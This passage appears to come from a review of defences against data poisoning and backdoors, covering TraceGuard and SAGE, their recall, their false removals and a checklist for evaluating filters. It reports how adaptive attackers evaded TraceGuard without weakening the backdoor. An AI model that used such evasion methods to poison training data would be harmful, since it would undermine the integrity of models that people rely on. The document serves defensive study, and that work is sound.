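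High recall didn't always stop the attack. Against ToxicTextCLIP, TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poison, but attack success went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test, removing all the poison lowered attack success to 1.55%, so the 8.7% that TraceGuard missed was enough to keep the attack working.

The researchers also tested attackers who knew how TraceGuard works, and the results only partly support its central idea. One set of changes to the images and texts in the BadCLIP++ attack cut TraceGuard's recall from 100% to 1%, but also cut the attack's success without any defence from 87.4% to 8.1%. Varying the wording of a third attack, which targets image search with text queries, lowered recall from 100% to 12.7%, while the attack's average success without a defence was 33.9%, up from 26.5%. These averages come from three runs that varied a lot, but they show no sign that hiding the poison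 weakened the attack.

TraceGuard measures only certain traces of how examples reinforce one another. A successful attack may need that reinforcement, but an attacker can sometimes change the traces without losing the effect.

TraceGuard also failed in more ordinary ways. When the poisoning rate was varied, it found none of the BadCLIP++ poison at any of the four rates tested between zero and 5%. It had found all of the poison in the main test, where the rate works out to about 0.3%, so low rates can't be the whole explanation. The choice of clean data probably matters too. Switching to a slightly different pretrained network also reduced recall on this attack from 100% to 1%.

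On datasets with no poison, TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the data when it all came from one source and 20% when it was a mixture of four. Within the mixture, it removed 41.4% of one source and 5.7% of another, so an honest contributor could lose a large part of their data.

### SAGE

*SAGE* (October 2026) starts from a handful of examples that an expert has inspected, including some confirmed to be poisoned. On CIFAR-10 the defender has two clean images from each class and two poisoned ones, 22 in total. A network trained on CIFAR-100, a different dataset, measures how similar every other image is to these 22. The estimated probability that image *i* is poisoned is

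$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(i,j)}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(i,j)}},$$

where *j* runs over the verified images, *g* is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and *τ* sets how much the closest matches dominate. SAGE removes an image if the result is at least 0.5.

With *τ* set to 10 for illustration, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to all 20 clean ones scores 0.67, and SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the poisoned examples were 0.8, it would score 0.42 and stay.

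SAGE did best against three targeted clean-label attacks, which use no trigger and are meant to change the prediction for one test image. With 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images poisoned, it found at least 480 of them on average and removed fewer than 1,000 images in total. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. On Tiny ImageNet it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but this cut one attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

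The defence was less effective against clean-label backdoors, including the attacks from *Wicked Oddities* that choose hard images to poison. At a 1% poisoning rate, the attack success rate fell from 91.2% to 13.1% for Narcissus. For the versions that choose hard images, it fell from 89.7% to 27.2% with a patch, from 93.7% to 34.0% with stripes and from 93.8% to 46.2% with a blended pattern. Accuracy stayed above 92%.

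SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images when the researchers picked its clean examples at random, several times as many as when they took two per class.

Finding the first two poisoned images may be the hardest part. According to *SAGE*, professional inspectors in an earlier study missed more than 86% of poisoned images of this type. The two images must also resemble the rest of the poison, which seems unlikely if several unrelated attackers contributed to the dataset. The researchers did not test deliberately varied poison or what happens when a poisoned image is wrongly verified as clean.

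### What a sound evaluation should include

Unlike partition voting, none of these defences guarantees a limit on the damage, so confidence in them has to come from tests. The tests so far have different gaps.

| Defence | Trusted data | Effect on unpoisoned data | Attack aimed at the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaDLoss | 250 clean examples | Not reported | Discussed but not tested |
| Telltale | None | Flags 1.24% of images | Only an existing attack aimed at other filters |
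| PGRL | Ten clean images per class | Accuracy of 92%, compared with 93% | Succeeded, but hardly needed the poison |
| TraceGuard | None | Removes 5% to 20% | Evaded detection without weakening in one of three cases |
| SAGE | Two clean images per class and two poisoned images | Not reported | Discussed but not tested |

An evaluation should include poison that the defender's own model learns late, and the evaluator should plot the poison's losses to confirm this. That model may not be slow to learn poison that a surrogate learned slowly. The evaluator should also try each trigger on a model trained on clean data. Otherwise, a trigger like the one in the PGRL test could make it look as if the filter had failed.

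Evaluations should test each attack at several low poisoning rates, including the lowest at which it still works, and state the number of poisoned samples. Results at a single rate can be badly misleading, as those for ABL against patch poison showed. Tests at low rates also need repeated runs, because a change of a few samples can determine whether the backdoor works.

Evaluators of any loss-based filter should measure losses at several checkpoints, from the first epochs to the end of training, and report the filter's recall at each. The same attack can produce different loss patterns in different training runs. Gao, Peng and colleagues found that Narcissus samples had higher losses than clean images throughout training, while Alex and colleagues found this only in the early epochs.

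Filters can be compared fairly only if each removes the same amount of data, and randomly removing that amount is a useful baseline. In the *TraceGuard* experiments, the BadCLIP++ attack still succeeded 88.8% of the time after random removal, compared with 4.2% after TraceGuard removed the same number of examples. After filtering, the evaluator should retrain the model and measure attack success, because the ToxicTextCLIP result shows that a filter's recall can be a poor guide to whether it stops the attack.

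The evaluator should report the share of clean data removed from each class or subgroup and the new model's accuracy on each. If a rare group makes up 1% of the test set and its accuracy falls from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy drops by only 0.4 points, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between training runs.
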